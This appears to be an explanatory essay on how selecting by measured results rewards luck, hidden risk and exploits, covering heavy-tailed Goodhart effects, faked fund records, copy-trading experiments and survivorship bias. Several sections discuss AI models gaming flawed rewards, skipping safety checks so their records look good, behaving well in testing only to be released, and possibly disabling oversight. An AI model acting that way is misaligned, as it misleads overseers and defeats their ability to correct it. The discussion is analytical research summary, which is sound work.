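They prove two opposite results, both for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have a light enough tail, as a bell curve does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit as selection gets stricter. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, that average falls back to the average of the whole population. Strict selection then does no better than picking at random, which is the "catastrophe" of the title. Precisely, the errors must be subexponential,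 meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the cause is almost always one huge error and not two fairly large ones.

The table shows both results for candidates whose true quality follows a standard bell curve with an average of 0. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Cauchy distribution.

| Lowest score selected | Average quality, bell-curve errors | Average quality, Cauchy errors |
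|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.10 |

With Cauchy errors, a score above 10 nearly always comes from an ordinary candidate with a very large error. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, score and goal are even negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

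Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard in training can fail. Developers often penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the model assigns a total probability of c/t to outputs that score above t, which raises its average score by roughly c. If scores are heavy-tailed, the original model already produced such outputs often enough that the penalty shrinks toward zero as t grows. The model can then reach any average score with almost no penalty and no gain in quality. This result holds even if errors are not independent of quality.

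It is less clear whether real scoring systems have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. The scores looked light-tailed on ordinary text, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains, but it covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Trading is a more likely setting for the catastrophe because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the score would prevent it, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge losses or gains into account.

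Light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection safe if the errors depend on quality. With exploits they probably do, because a candidate that fakes a result can skip the work. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence is the reason. They also describe a toy example in which a model can adjust how good its answers are, how often it cheats and how much it gains from each cheat. Once the gains from cheating are large, the model loses less by letting quality slip than by cheating less often.

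### Faking skill by selling insurance

In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a strategy that combines hidden risk with deception. In their example, Oz, who has no investment skill, starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts, each paying the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year. The buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract, and Oz puts all the money in Treasury bills yielding 4%.

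In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the tenth, Oz pays out $111 million, which leaves his investors about $4.5 million. On average the fund earns only what Treasury bills pay. But it has a 59% chance of going five years without a crash, and with standard hedge fund fees Oz can expect to earn over $19 million in that time. In a more realistic version, which Foster and Young take from the economist Andrew Lo, the fund sells insurance against a sharp fall in the stock market, and the premiums look like the result of skill until the market falls.

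Foster and Young prove that a manager without skill can imitate any series of above-market returns with a probability equal to 1 divided by the series' total growth relative to the benchmark. Someone who fakes an extra return of α per year therefore has a (1 + α)^(−T) chance of lasting T years without a crash.

| Faked extra return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
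| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

If 100 managers each independently fake 10% a year, about 39 of them will still have perfect records after ten years. All 39 will rank above a manager whose skill really adds 5% a year.

The strategy is very risky, but every year before the crash brings the same extra return, so the risk doesn't show in the record. An investor who measured risk by how much past returns varied would rate the fund as safe. More frequent reports don't help, because a manager who can fake a yearly return can fake the matching daily returns with the same overall chance of success.

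Penalties don't separate the two kinds of manager. Suppose a skilled manager can reliably double money over the life of a fund, so an unskilled one has a 50% chance of imitating the result. Each must deposit $1 million, which they forfeit if the fund crashes. The unskilled manager has a 50% chance of losing the deposit and a 50% chance of earning the fee, so the fund is worth running if the fee exceeds $1 million. The skilled manager never forfeits the deposit but could have doubled it by investing it, so they also need a fee above $1 million. Any deposit large enough to deter unskilled managers who care only about average profit also deters skilled ones. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate the two on their returns alone, and that investors need to see what the manager holds.

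An AI agent could build a similar record without intending to deceive. If it skips a safety check that matters in one task out of 1,000, it will look faster than its rivals and still have a 90% chance of getting through 100 test tasks without an accident.

### Does training favor whatever gets a model selected?

So far p has been fixed, but training can change it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from the principle that training strengthens the parts of a model that cause behavior leading to their own selection. They call these parts cognitive patterns. Some of them are motivations, in the limited sense that they favor actions expected to lead to a particular result.

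Their main example is a coding model whose reward depends on passing test cases and on a score from a reward model. Some of the test cases are wrong. A model that aims only to write correct code will fail those, so it earns less reward than one that passes every test by whatever means. Whenever the reward is flawed in this way, training pushes somewhat against the behavior the developer intended.

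Models with different motivations could all earn the maximum reward. A model might pursue reward itself, or it might pursue some long-term goal and seek reward only because this gets it deployed. It might also have a collection of habits that happen to score well, such as writing code to fit the known tests. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that these models could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. A model with only a collection of habits is unlikely to form a competent plan in a new situation, whereas a model with a long-term goal might try to disable oversight.

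Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to maximize reward. Many current models probably finish training without learning some exploits that would have earned reward, because they never tried them, and their behavior stays close to what they learned from text before that training. Early penalties can also stop a model from finding a subtler version of the same exploit. Developers then select again by testing models before release. This should remove many models that openly pursue reward, but it may favor any that behave well only to be released.

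The model describes tendencies, and Mallen and Shlegeris present it as a simplification that much more advanced AI development could make useless. Mallen has since added that it leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on the AI's motivations. Anthropic has proposed an alternative, the persona selection model, in which a language model is like an actor who can play many characters, including the AI assistant. If that is right, an AI's willingness to cheat may depend on the character that training brings out as well as on which behavior scored best.

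### The dispute over natural selection

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a much broader argument, summarized in *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025). Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three conditions. He expects advanced AI to become selfish and seek dominance, since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

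The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many docile and obedient animals. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release in going from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the models did not reproduce by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call this human control domestication, and they expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They also point out that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

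One objection to Boudry and Friederich is that competition will force developers to accept dangerous systems. They answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded safety. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and is harder to understand. Another objection is that a capable AI could pretend to be docile. They reply that an AI would need selfish aims before it had a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people neglect the argument from selection, which relies on a proven mechanism, in favor of the contested idea that any sufficiently intelligent system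 will try to preserve itself.

Boudry and Friederich's argument against expecting selfish AI is reasonable while people control which systems get copied, but it applies less well to exploits. They quote Darwin's remark about selective breeding that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". An exploit that nobody has noticed looks like good performance, so careful and careless developers alike will select a candidate that uses it. The candidate doesn't need to be selfish or to pretend anything.

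Pilgrim and colleagues saw a small example of this gap when accuracy collapsed in the simulated market that charged agents for the length of their output. They note that the result resembles the selfish behavior Hendrycks describes, but no agent was pursuing its own interest. The market paid for every answer, right or wrong, and a human breeder who looked at the answers could have stopped the decline.

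## Laboratory experiments on people who copy top earners

A selector who can see how a result came about may still choose by the result alone. Economists have tested this by giving volunteers a gamble, showing them what earlier players earned from it, and recording whom they copy. The calculations so far assumed a selector who always takes the top score, but these volunteers can also look further down the list, weigh the odds themselves or ignore everyone else.

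### Four assets and a copy button

In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg, modeled on platforms such as eToro. Each student chose one of four imaginary assets, labeled A to D from least to most risky. Every asset started at a price of 100 and ran for 40 periods. Students could sell in any period, and a higher selling price earned them more. They knew the odds in the table and could simulate as many price paths as they liked before choosing. The average final prices can be calculated from these odds.

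| Asset | Price change per period, equally likely | Chance per period of a permanent crash to 50 | Average final price if held to the end | Matching lottery (heads / tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 100 | €8 / €7.20 |
| B | +5% or −4% | None | 122 | €15 / €6.40 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% | 127 | €18.60 / €4 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 4% | 118 | €20.80 / €0.80 |

Before investing, each student picked one of the four coin-flip lotteries in the last column. Apesteguia and colleagues used this choice to predict which asset the student should want. They assumed that a person values an amount of money x as

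u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r measures dislike of risk. Someone with an r of 0 cares only about the average, someone with a higher r will give up part of the average for safety, and someone with a negative r likes risk for its own sake. The researchers set the odds so that people switch between lotteries and between assets at the same values of r, namely 5, 0.34 and −0.17. A student who took the €15 / €6.40 lottery should therefore want asset B.

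Asset D suits almost nobody. It has an 80% chance of crashing within 40 periods, and its average final price is lower than that of B or C. Selling at the best possible moments would add only about 1 to that average. Just three of the 176 students chose the lottery that predicts choosing D.

The students' lottery choices roughly predicted how they would invest. When they first invested, before seeing anyone else's results, 45% chose the predicted asset and 86% came within one step of it. But 21.6% chose D. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that presenting a gamble as a financial product may itself make people more willing to take risks.

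All the students then invested a second time. A baseline group of 80 simply repeated the task. Another 48 first saw a list of those 80 players' first-round assets, selling periods and profits, sorted from highest profit to lowest and shown five at a time. The last 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each name. A student who pressed it received the copied player's second-round earnings, which the list did not show.

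| Group | Chose D in round one | Chose D in round two |
|---|---|---|
| No information (80 students) | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| List (48) | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| List and copy button (48) | 31.3% | 64.6%, including those who copied a player who had held D |

The counts in Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer's *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019) match the second-round percentages for the first two groups. They also match the 51.6% who chose D among students who had the button but copied nobody.

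The second-round figures alone exaggerate the effect, because the three groups already differed in round one, before anyone had seen a list. Between rounds, the share of students choosing D rose by 17.5 percentage points with no information, 25 with the list and about 33 with the button. The list's effect is clearer in the share choosing the cautious options, A and B, which fell from 54% to 17% in the group with the list, but only from 50% to 40% in the group with no information.

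Students who saw the list also took more risk after choosing. Those who held D sold it after about 21 periods on average, compared with 11 in the baseline group. The chance of a crash is 36% over 11 periods and 58% over 21.

### Whom the students copied

Of the 48 students with a copy button, 17 used it. Twelve of those 17 copied the top earner, and 15 copied someone in the top five. Fifteen also copied a player who had held D, although only 12 of the 80 players on the list had held it.

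Holders of D reached the top because a D that does not crash grows very fast. After 20 periods, the average price of such a D is 199, compared with 110 for B. Players whose D had crashed ranked lower, and many students never looked that far down the list. Of the students with the copy button, 29% stopped after the first five names, compared with 4% of those who had only the list. About 40% of students with the button looked at the five lowest earners.

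The students who chose the safest lotteries, and so seemed to dislike risk most, were the most likely to copy. Apesteguia and colleagues estimate that choosing a lottery one step safer was associated with a 33% higher probability of copying. The estimate is based on 48 people, and the relationship was only weakly significant after the researchers controlled for other traits. If the relationship is real, copying attracted the people for whom the riskiest asset was least suitable. They may have thought that copying a proven winner was cautious, but the experiment did not test their reasons.

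### Whether copying made people worse off

The 2018 working paper concluded that copy trading reduces "ex-ante welfare". BSE Focus' *Copy trading and its implications for risk taking*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, explains that welfare fell because the students took more risk than they had in the lottery task, and more than people did when they could not copy. They picked worse gambles by the standard of their own earlier choices, whether or not the gambles paid off.

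In the abstract of the journal article, *Copy Trading* (2020), the same researchers still conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking, but they no longer mention welfare. The more modest wording fits the evidence better. Judging that a student chose wrongly requires knowing what that student wanted, and the lottery predicted students' exact asset choices less than half the time. The baseline group also moved toward D in the second round without seeing anyone else's results. Apesteguia and colleagues call the choice of benchmark difficult, though they argue that the students' tastes are unlikely to have changed within a 45-minute session.

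Actual earnings can't show whether copying was a good strategy. The group with the copy button had the highest average payoff of the three, mainly because the top earner, whom 12 students copied, switched to the moderate asset B in round two and did well with it. Those 12 students had chosen someone with a winning record in D, but their payoffs all depended on that person's single investment in B, and all of them would have lost if it had gone badly.

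### Imitating the lucky in other games

People also copy top earners outside asset markets. In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2007) asked people to make a decision whose result depended partly on luck. Participants could first look up others who had faced the same problem, ranked by success. They mostly looked up and imitated lucky risk-takers, although other players' records would have helped them work out a good answer.

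A second experiment used a takeover game, in which imitation can either help or hurt. In the usual form of this game, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a bidder. Only the owner knows the value, and sells if the bid is at least that high. A bid of 60 therefore succeeds only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. Such companies are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the bidder, so the bidder loses an average of 15 per purchase. In general, a bidder who buys a company for b loses b/4 on average.

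People bid anyway, which is another case of the winner's curse. A bid of b can earn at most b/2, so the largest profits go to people who bid high and happen to buy a valuable company. Anyone who imitates them will bid too much.

Offerman and Schotter also used a version with a "loser's curse", in which people tend to bid too little. Participants again imitated the successful, and this time imitation improved their bids. Looking at others made people appear more risk-seeking in all the tasks, so imitation helped only in tasks that rewarded more risk. In the published version of *Imitation and luck* (2009), they conclude that "imitate the best" describes behavior well even though it was not the optimal rule in any of the tasks.

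### What a ranking does to the people on it

The 80 players on the Heidelberg list had no reason to aim for the top, because their pay depended only on their own selling price. People who work in finance often care about their rank. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel found in an experiment that rankings led underperforming financial professionals to take more risk.

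*Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets* (Gortner and van der Weele, 2019) describes this and similar findings as low earners taking risks to catch up. Suppose a trader is 2 points behind a rival whose result is already final, and the trader's remaining gain averages zero. If that gain has a standard deviation of 1 point, the trader has a 2% chance of overtaking the rival. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is 25%. A trader who is 2 points ahead has reason to play safe, because more risk raises the chance of losing the lead.

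Here the ranking gives people an incentive to gamble. Selection can then add to this effect, because the few whose gambles succeed rise to the top and others copy them.

### When seeing others made people more cautious

Gortner and van der Weele's own experiment found the opposite effect. Ten traders in each market bought and sold shares in an ice-cream firm and a glove firm. An ice-cream share paid 100 if the weather was hot and nothing if it was cold, and a glove share did the reverse. Hot and cold weather were equally likely. Each trader started every round with ten shares of one firm and none of the other, and could remove all risk by trading until they held equal numbers of both. The researchers measured risk as the difference between the two holdings.

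In one version of the experiment, traders saw only their own portfolio, and in another they also saw the current portfolios of four other traders. The average difference in holdings over the last five of the ten rounds was 4.69 shares without this information and 3.72 with it. By the end of the experiment, peer information had reduced risk-taking by 27%. In an earlier version of the paper, with 198 participants instead of 278, the reduction was 36% (Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele, 2014, *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*). The researchers had not predicted the reduction, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had set out to test.

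Differences in the information participants saw probably explain much of the conflict with the Heidelberg experiment. The Heidelberg list showed what each player had earned, and a student who looked only at the top saw no losses. The traders' screen showed what every portfolio would pay in both hot and cold weather. For example, a trader could see that a neighbor with ten ice-cream shares would receive either 1,500 or 500 in the experiment's currency. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that showing outcomes that did not happen may have drawn attention to the safer portfolios.

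The tasks also differed. The traders' two kinds of share both paid 50 on average, so a lopsided portfolio added risk without adding expected profit, whereas in Heidelberg, moving from A to B or C raised the average. The traders also had no copy button and had ten rounds in which to learn. Those whose earnings stood out from their group's seem to have then moved toward more balanced portfolios.

In another version of the market, closer to a leaderboard, the highest earner in each group received a star after each round. The star had no cash value but stayed visible to the others. Risk-taking showed no clear downward trend in these markets, and by the last round the average difference in holdings was about one share greater than with peer information alone. Most of this came from a jump in the final round, and without that round the difference is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence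 that celebrating the winner undoes the caution that comes from seeing everyone's portfolio. Giving the star to the lowest earner instead had no detectable effect compared with peer information alone.

### When the lowest earner had to leave

Selection can also work by removing the worst performers, as when a firm dismisses its lowest-ranked staff. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, with 336 students. The students played in groups of four. Each round, every player received 100 points and decided how many to invest in competing for a prize of another 100, which the group shared in proportion to their investments. After every round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one player. In half of the sessions the newcomer replaced that round's lowest earner, and in the other half the newcomer replaced a player the computer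 picked at random. All players knew which rule applied.

From the fourth replacement cycle onward, players invested an average of 25.0 points when the lowest earner was removed and 27.7 when removal was random. Theory predicts more aggressive play when the lowest earner is removed, because players who care only about profit should each invest 18.75 points, while players who want to outlast the others should each invest 25. Investments also varied much less when the lowest earner was removed, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points compared with 19.0 under random removal. Over the whole experiment, the difference between the averages was not statistically significant, but the spread was still clearly smaller when the lowest earner was removed.

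The payoff formula explains the result. If a player invests x and the four players together invest S, the player ends the round with

100 − x + 100x/S = 100 + x(100/S − 1)

When S is above 100, the term in brackets is negative, so every point invested loses money and the player who invests the most earns the least. Under random removal, players invested 27.7 on average, so S was about 111. Removing the lowest earner from such a group would usually have removed the player who invested the most. When S is below 100, the player who invests the least earns the least. A player who invests exactly 25 never earns less than the average of the other three, so they can be removed only if all four tie.

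These payoffs involved no luck, so a reckless investor could not reach the top by chance, as a holder of D could. Participants could also find a safe strategy with an on-screen calculator. The rule applied only to the bottom of the ranking, where, as the earlier calculations showed, strict removal tends to eliminate erratic candidates. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from players adapting to the rule and how much from the removal of those who didn't. Both probably contributed, since players who survived longer under the rule also invested closer to 25.

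The experiment does not contradict the claim that picking top earners favors risk-takers, because that claim depends on luck and the experiment involved none. It does show that the term "selection pressure" is too broad for predicting whether people will take more or less risk.

### People and programs as selectors

People select less strictly than the formulas assume. Only 12 of the 48 Heidelberg students with a copy button copied the top earner, whereas a program that keeps the highest-scoring agent picks the top entry every time. But the list of earners also changed the choices of students who copied nobody, an influence that would not affect such a program. A developer who reads a leaderboard and then gives their own agent a bolder strategy would be influenced in a similar way.

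Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. The Heidelberg students knew the exact odds of a crash, could see which asset each player had held, and had a simulator. Some copy-trading platforms assign risk scores to traders, which Apesteguia and colleagues consider a step in the right direction. But they expect the riskiest traders in each risk category to still dominate its ranking. They think advising people to copy several traders who invest in different things may help more.

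Apesteguia and colleagues expect the effects to be stronger on real platforms, because people join those platforms to copy others and because luck is harder to recognize there than in a game with known odds. The effects could also be weaker outside the laboratory, because the students earned an average of €11.66 and had only one chance to copy, so they could not learn from a bad experience.

None of these experiments measured how AI agents behave. Who reaches the top depends on how many candidates take risks and how much risk they take, and nothing suggests that a set of AI agents would have the same mix as 80 students. The tasks also had no loopholes, so the results bear only on the claim about variance, not the one about rule-breaking.

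Human winners can also take less risk later. Four of the 12 players who held asset D in the first round chose a safer one in the second. An unchanged copy of a winning agent, however, keeps whatever tendency to take risks helped it win.

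## Records of investment funds and copy-trading platforms

Fund records cover decades and involve far more money than any laboratory game, but many leave out the funds that failed. *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (Sirri and Tufano, 1998) studied American mutual funds, which pool many investors' savings under one manager. Most of its data came from a company that deleted a fund's history when the fund closed, which creates survivorship bias.

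### How missing funds create the appearance of skill

Funds that perform badly are the most likely to close, so the average return of the remaining funds overstates the average for all funds. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that when some funds are riskier than others, closures can also make winners appear to repeat even if no fund has any skill. This can mislead investors, who often check whether last year's winners did well again this year because they assume luck would not repeat.

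Suppose half of all funds are steady and half are risky. Both kinds match the market on average, and each year's result is independent of the last. Yearly results have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for steady funds and 15 for risky ones. Any fund that trails the market by more than 10 points in a year closes, and the data company deletes its record.

In any year, about 2% of steady funds and 25% of risky ones fall that far behind, so the deletions remove many more bad years from the risky funds' records than from the steady funds'. In the remaining data, risky funds seem to beat the market by 6.4 points a year and steady funds by 0.3.

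A fund that beat the market by more than 10 points in its first year is probably risky. If it is still in the database after its second year, that year was probably good too, because a bad one would have removed it. The table covers the funds that survive both years.

| First-year result relative to the market | Share of these funds that are risky | Average second-year result |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 points | 40% | +2.7 |
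| −5 to +5 points | 23% | +1.7 |
| +5 to +10 points | 40% | +2.7 |
| Above +10 points | 89% | +5.8 |

Among these survivors, the first-year winners also did better than the first-year losers in the second year, by 0.9 points. No manager in the example has any skill or reacts to any reward, so the pattern comes from selection alone.

Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) repeated the 1992 simulation in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*. They created 600 imaginary funds with equal skill and made luck more variable in funds whose sensitivity to the market was unusually high or low. Dropping the worst 10% each year left 393 funds after four years. When they split these survivors into two groups by past performance, the better group again appeared to keep winning.

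When they used eight groups, the pattern was J-shaped, as it is in the table. Funds at the very bottom did better the next year than funds slightly above them, because more of the bottom funds were risky. The later results of real mutual funds instead rose almost without a break from the worst group to the best, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that real performance does persist in the short run.

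Simulations in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* also suggest that the bias is too weak to explain all of the apparent skill. Removing funds after one bad year always produced less false persistence than the persistence researchers had found in real funds. When survival depended on results over several years, the bias instead made results appear to reverse, because a fund that survives a terrible year under such a rule must usually have had a good year as well.

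Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues judged the effect strong enough to explain the evidence of persistence available in 1992. The later work makes that explanation less likely, but does not mean investors can easily pick winners. In the research that Sirri and Tufano reviewed, persistence was clearest among the worst funds, and the evidence on top funds was mixed.

### The size of the bias

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) measures how much missing funds inflate average returns. It follows every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and, when a fund merged into another, uses the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) finds that missing funds substantially change the conclusions of mutual fund studies, and that the effect varies with the kind of test, the form of survivorship and the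 length of the period studied.

*Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, estimates the size of this bias using alpha, the part of a fund's return not explained by its exposure to broad market risks. The median alpha was −0.07% a month among surviving funds but −0.12% among all funds. Looking only at survivors therefore overstates the median by about 0.6 percentage points a year and hides over 40% of the typical fund's shortfall.

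Differences of this size can matter to an investor choosing between funds. *Survivorship Bias* (2025), a paper by the investment manager WEDGE Capital Management about products for large institutions, argues that the bias could easily tip a decision to hire or fire a manager and could appear to justify most of the fees active managers charge.

Dimensional's estimate is for the typical fund. In the example above, the bias was about 20 times as large for risky funds as for steady ones, so a modest overall estimate can be much too low for the riskiest strategies.

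### Investors reward the very top

Investors select funds by results even when they see every fund. Sirri and Tufano ranked 690 funds by one-year return within each fund type between 1971 and 1990. They then measured each fund's net inflow the next year, meaning its growth beyond what its investment returns produced.

Within the top fifth, a fund that ranked five percentiles higher attracted extra money equal to about 8.4% of its assets. Elsewhere in the ranking, the same improvement brought between 0% and 1.4%. Investors hardly punished the worst funds. Because funds missing from the data might explain this result, Sirri and Tufano repeated the analysis for 1987 to 1990, when they also had data on 58 closed funds. They treated each closed fund as having lost all its money in its final year, and the pattern remained.

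Investors also barely discounted returns that came from taking risks. A fund's simple one-year ranking predicted its inflows even when Sirri and Tufano controlled for performance adjusted for market risk. Among funds with the same ranking, more volatile ones attracted slightly less money, but this effect was at best marginally significant.

Investors were more likely to choose winning funds that marketing had brought to their attention. The link between high returns and inflows was strongest for funds that charged higher fees, and Sirri and Tufano interpret higher fees as a sign of greater spending on marketing.

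The pattern continued in data from 1999 to 2022, in which new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024, *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*). Yet the economists Berk and Green describe research showing that fund managers' past relative performance, which investors chase, largely fails to predict their future relative performance.

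Investors select funds by moving money into the top performers, which also gives funds an incentive to take risks. Funds charge fees on the money they manage, so inflows raise their income. Suppose a fund at the 80th percentile can make a bet that is equally likely to move it up or down 15 percentiles. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, success would bring in new money worth about 25% of the fund's assets, while failure would lose it about 1%. The bet would raise the expected inflow by about 12% of assets, even if it added nothing to the fund's expected return.

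### Do losing managers gamble?

Researchers have found it harder to establish whether managers respond to this incentive. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) compared how much the returns of 334 growth-oriented funds varied in the earlier and later parts of each year from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than winning funds did, as if their managers were gambling to catch up.

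Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns, and the pattern disappeared. The six monthly returns in half a year give only a rough estimate of volatility. Monthly estimates can also be biased because a fund's daily returns are correlated with one another. Busse concluded that this bias caused the difference between the monthly and daily results.

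Busse's criticism applies less directly to *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1995), because Chevalier and Ellison looked at what funds owned. They used data for 1982 to 1992 to estimate how inflows depended on performance, then worked out which funds would gain from more risk and which from less, given their returns so far that year. They compared the funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that risk had changed in the direction they predicted from these incentives.

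Managers' behavior may also have changed over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, but not after, poorly performing funds took more risk late in the year. Managers also shifted risk less when inflows depended less on ranking at the very top, as one would expect if they were responding to the reward.

Chen and colleagues explain the older findings differently. They argue that winning funds may reduce their risk while losing funds do nothing unusual, which would also leave the losing funds with more volatile returns. Their theory predicts that a leading fund will reduce its risk only if its lead is large enough, because any one of its many rivals might get lucky.

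Suppose a leader has ten rivals who are tied with one another, and each rival's remaining gain follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The leader can either stop taking risk or take as much as each rival does.

| Leader's current lead | Chance of winning with no more risk | Chance of winning with the rivals' level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 79% | 66% |

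A leader who is only 0.5 ahead has to keep gambling, because the best of ten rivals will almost certainly gain more than that, but a leader who is 2 ahead does better to stop.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly records of individual funds. They compared volatility before and after the end of June. Funds in the top fifth of the ranking reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. Nearly all of this reduction came from the highest-ranked funds. The top 5% reduced their volatility by 1.9 points, while funds between the 80th and 90th percentiles hardly changed. When the researchers used only December as the later period, the reduction for the top 5% was about 2.3 points.

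Funds in the bottom fifth also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the theory does not predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results may fear losing their jobs.

Selection could also produce part of this pattern without any decision by managers. Funds that happened to take unusually high risks in the first half of the year are more likely to be near the top or bottom by June. If their risk then returns to normal, both groups will seem to have become cautious. Chen and colleagues reply that this should affect leaders and losers alike, but distance from the rest of the field mattered more for leaders. That supports the view that managers responded deliberately, but doesn't rule out selection as part of the explanation.

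The evidence that rankings influence how much risk managers take is stronger than the evidence that losing managers gamble. These studies also can't show how much risk rankings encourage from the start. In Chen and colleagues' theory, every manager begins the year by taking as much risk as possible, because an early lead is valuable. Comparing the two halves of the year would miss this.

If leaders do become more cautious, a winner's recent record can mislead investors. A fund that took large risks until June and then protected its lead will look safe in December, even though its rank still depends on those earlier risks.

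### The gap just below zero

The managers discussed so far reported their results honestly. Some hedge fund managers may not, and they have more opportunity to adjust the figures. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. They often own assets that rarely trade, so their managers have to estimate what these assets are worth. *Discontinuities in Returns* (2021) explains that researchers usually can't observe what managers do, so they look for suspicious patterns in the returns.

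Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, combined the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found that small gains were much more common than small losses, leaving a gap in the distribution just below zero. This raises the suspicion that managers who had lost slightly reported a slight gain instead.

They considered several other explanations. The gap appeared in both active and closed funds and in funds of all ages, so survivorship bias probably did not cause it. It was absent in the three months before an audit, when skilled managers should have been just as good at avoiding small losses but dishonest ones had more reason to be careful. It also disappeared when they measured returns over two months at a time, which suggested that small gains tended to reverse soon afterwards.

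In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, Jorion and Schwarz identified an innocent reason why small gains can outnumber small losses in hedge fund records. Hedge funds usually take a share of profits as a fee but don't refund part of a loss. With a 20% fee, a 1% gain becomes 0.8% for the investor, while a 1% loss stays 1%. The fee moves all gains closer to zero, so returns just above zero become 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as common as returns just below it, even if everyone is honest.

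Their data supported this explanation. Funds that charged no such fee showed a gap only after Jorion and Schwarz subtracted a hypothetical fee from their returns. Hedge funds that mainly traded shares had a gap after fees but not before. Funds with harder-to-sell assets still had a smaller gap before fees, but so did mutual funds that invested in assets other than shares, and their managers could not manipulate the prices. One likely reason is that yields on bonds and similar assets rarely fall below zero.

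The gap is therefore poor evidence that misreporting is widespread. The result for two-month returns is also weaker than it looks, because adding two independent monthly returns tends to smooth out a sudden jump in either month's distribution, whatever caused it. The change before audits is harder to explain with fees alone, so some managers may still have adjusted their figures.

A pattern with innocent causes can still help investigators decide where to look. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (2018) calls the gap the best-known predictor of detected hedge fund fraud. Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, found that funds with a history of legal or regulatory charges showed a set of warning signs more often than other funds.

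*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) reports that 195 of 8,770 hedge funds had been the target of regulatory action or investor lawsuits. One warning sign, returns that looked random, appeared in 51% of funds charged with reporting violations and 23% of funds without known problems. Even if it had appeared in 51% of all 195 problem funds, it would have flagged about 100 of them along with nearly 2,000 funds without known problems. The sign is therefore useful for choosing which funds to inspect, but not for deciding which are guilty.

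In December 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011) announced actions against three firms and six people as part of a program that uses statistical screening to look for abnormal hedge fund returns. The alleged misconduct included false valuations and misrepresented returns.

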